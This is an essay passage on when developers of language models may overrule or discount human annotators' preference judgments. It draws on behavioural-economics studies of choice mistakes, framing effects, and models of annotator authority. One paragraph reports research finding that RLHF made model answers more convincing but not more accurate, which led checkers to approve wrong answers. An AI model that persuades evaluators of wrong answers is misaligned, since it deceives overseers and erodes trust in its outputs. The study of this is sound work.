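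In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data so that people with many violations no longer counted for more. Participants favoured the real rule over its absurd opposite for only two of the six rules, the one about C being available and the one about A, B and C in order. The rule about repeated questions had too few conflicts with its opposite to allow a fair test. When the researchers repeated the experiment for the rule about C with 451 people online, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the real rule and 7% of those of its opposite. The difference is convincing, but participants left most violations uncorrected.

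Any such test also risks teaching people what to say, as training may have done with mug prices. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both main approaches as involving some "education" or "preaching". A developer who asks annotators to reconsider should therefore include some bogus corrections. If annotators accept those just as readily, their agreement with the real ones is little evidence that their original judgments were mistaken.

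### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three methods for identifying choices that someone could improve on. When they applied the methods to people's preference for a sure payment over a small gamble, each led to a different conclusion.

| Test | Result | Verdict on preferring the sure payment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person understand the options? | People with correct tables took the sure payment 75% of the time, others 67% | Not caused by misunderstanding |
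| Was the person confident? | It was the choice in 43% of decisions with low confidence and 78% of the rest | Gambling looks like the mistake |
| Does the same pattern appear where it must be an error? | 76% took the sure payment, and 64% took its counterpart in tasks without risk | Preferring it looks like the mistake |

The confidence test fails because people have many reasons to feel unsure. Someone who buys a raffle ticket, for example, can be quite unsure that she will be glad she bought it without thinking that she decided badly. In a follow-up experiment, participants explained their doubts about the choices they felt least confident in. For half of the risky choices, a top reason was that the option they had picked might turn out badly. Reasons that implied a flaw in the decision, such as not understanding the options or relying on a crude shortcut, ranked at the top for only 22%.

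The last test in the table, which Oprea used with his mirrors, failed here mainly because participants mistook the tasks without risk for gambles. The comprehension test was the most reliable of the three, though it missed many errors. Bernheim and colleagues argue that if the purpose is to overrule choices people made freely, wrongly rejecting good choices does more harm than missing bad ones, and the standard of proof should be high.

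In preference data, an annotator's low confidence is not enough reason to discount their answer. They may feel unsure because the two responses are almost equally good, which is useful information.

### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Correcting a bias usually means looking for the choice a person would have made without it. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which the person's psychology distorts. They saw no psychological evidence for such an agent.

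A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. An adviser who wants to correct for the display has to know what she would choose without its influence. But the customer may not have reasoned badly. Seeing the cake made her want it, and perfect reasoning wouldn't tell her which of her two desires is the true one.

This objection doesn't rule out every correction. A person who tries to get the larger of two fixed sums and takes the smaller one has failed by her own standard, even if her other preferences are inconsistent. The objection is more serious for a reward model, which assigns each response a single value as though every annotator had one in mind. Google DeepMind's proposal to invert a model of human error also needs such a value. If annotators form their preferences while answering, the calculation will still produce a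 number, but it won't recover a preference they already had.

### Errors that a fact can establish

Overruling a judgment is easiest to defend when someone can check the answer. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had crowdworkers look for errors in outputs that varied in assertiveness, and the crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in assertive outputs. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could make a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate. People given three to ten minutes to check an answer approved wrong answers more often after RLHF, by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 points for programming problems.

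Those models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current annotation. But no change of wording would make the approved answers correct, and the developer can reject them without a theory of human bias.

If an annotator chooses a response that contains mistakes, she made an error if she was asked which response was accurate. But if she was asked which one she preferred, she may have liked its style without noticing the mistakes. She would presumably want to know about them, and telling her and seeing how she reacts is a better test than guessing.

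Helping people check can also work better than correcting them afterwards. In Bernheim and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people who chose first and filled in the tables later took the smaller of the two fixed sums in 24% of the tasks without risk, compared with 11% for people who filled in the table before each choice. The researchers assigned the order at random, so writing down the facts first, or practising with the tables, probably made the difference.

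### Who may overrule an annotator

A developer can be right that an annotator's judgment is mistaken and still lack the standing to overrule it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that this standing depends on why the developer asked for the judgment. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how a model should behave, because they represent the public.

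| Role of annotators | Good reason to overrule them |
|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | The developer disagrees |
| Evidence about facts | Stronger evidence points the other way |
| Evidence about a community's views | The annotators are a poor guide to that community |
| Authority | They went beyond the question they had the right to decide |

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, says that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning those of the researchers. The company counted it against applicants for annotation work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. A developer who uses annotators to reproduce its researchers' preferences can reject any answer, and calling the answer biased gives no further reason to reject it.

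Anthropic told its annotators much less in the same year, letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne classes this as seeking evidence. A developer who seeks evidence has a reason to take an unwelcome answer seriously, though other evidence may outweigh it. For example, the conjunction rule settles which statement about Linda is mathematically more probable, however many annotators disagree, but it doesn't settle which description of her readers find believable.

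Authority is much rarer. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has none, but a group can acquire it if it represents the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Developers could object that they write the questions, pay the annotators and take the blame for the model, so nobody they hire can have authority over them. Coyne answers that governments set up independent agencies and then accept their rulings. But he agrees that developers have a strong claim to decide matters of style, and he sees value in keeping responsibility with someone the public can hold to account.

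He would let a representative group decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. It makes sense to keep that decision separate from the accuracy of the answer, because a vote can't change who won.

A developer creates a problem when it claims one role for its annotators and treats them according to another. Coyne warns that a company may appear to hand responsibility to the public while keeping control. Discarding answers as biased makes this easy. If a company says its model reflects people's preferences, but has removed the preferences that a judge model rated poorly, the result reflects the company's views about which people to believe. The company may have good reasons for those views, but it should present them as its own.

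### Badly worded questions outside the laboratory

Someone could accept all of this and still object that people face bad questions outside experiments too. A patient who reads only about a treatment's death rate may refuse it and suffer for it, even if a psychologist would blame the leaflet.

Harm caused by the leaflet is just as real, but the hospital can remedy it differently, by printing both the survival rate and the death rate. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions removed more than half of the framing effect without anyone having to decide which option people ought to prefer. A doctor who overruled the patient would have to guess what she would have chosen after reading a better leaflet, and the next patient would still get the old one.

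The purpose of the answers also matters. A hospital that wants to predict how many patients will refuse a treatment should test the leaflet it uses, even if its wording is misleading. If the hospital wants to know what patients value, it needs to try several wordings.

Developers of language models often need both kinds of information. Users will ask ambiguous questions, and if annotators take "probable" to mean "plausible", many users are likely to as well. A model could learn from these annotators to ask which meaning the user intends, or to answer for both. Developers can keep this information by recording the exact question with each answer. When they need to know what people prefer, they can ask a clearer question.

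Sometimes whoever asks a question profits when people misunderstand it. A company might design a subscription form so that customers sign up by accident. A regulator can give those customers the protection they need by banning the form and ordering refunds, without having to show that anyone's judgment was biased.
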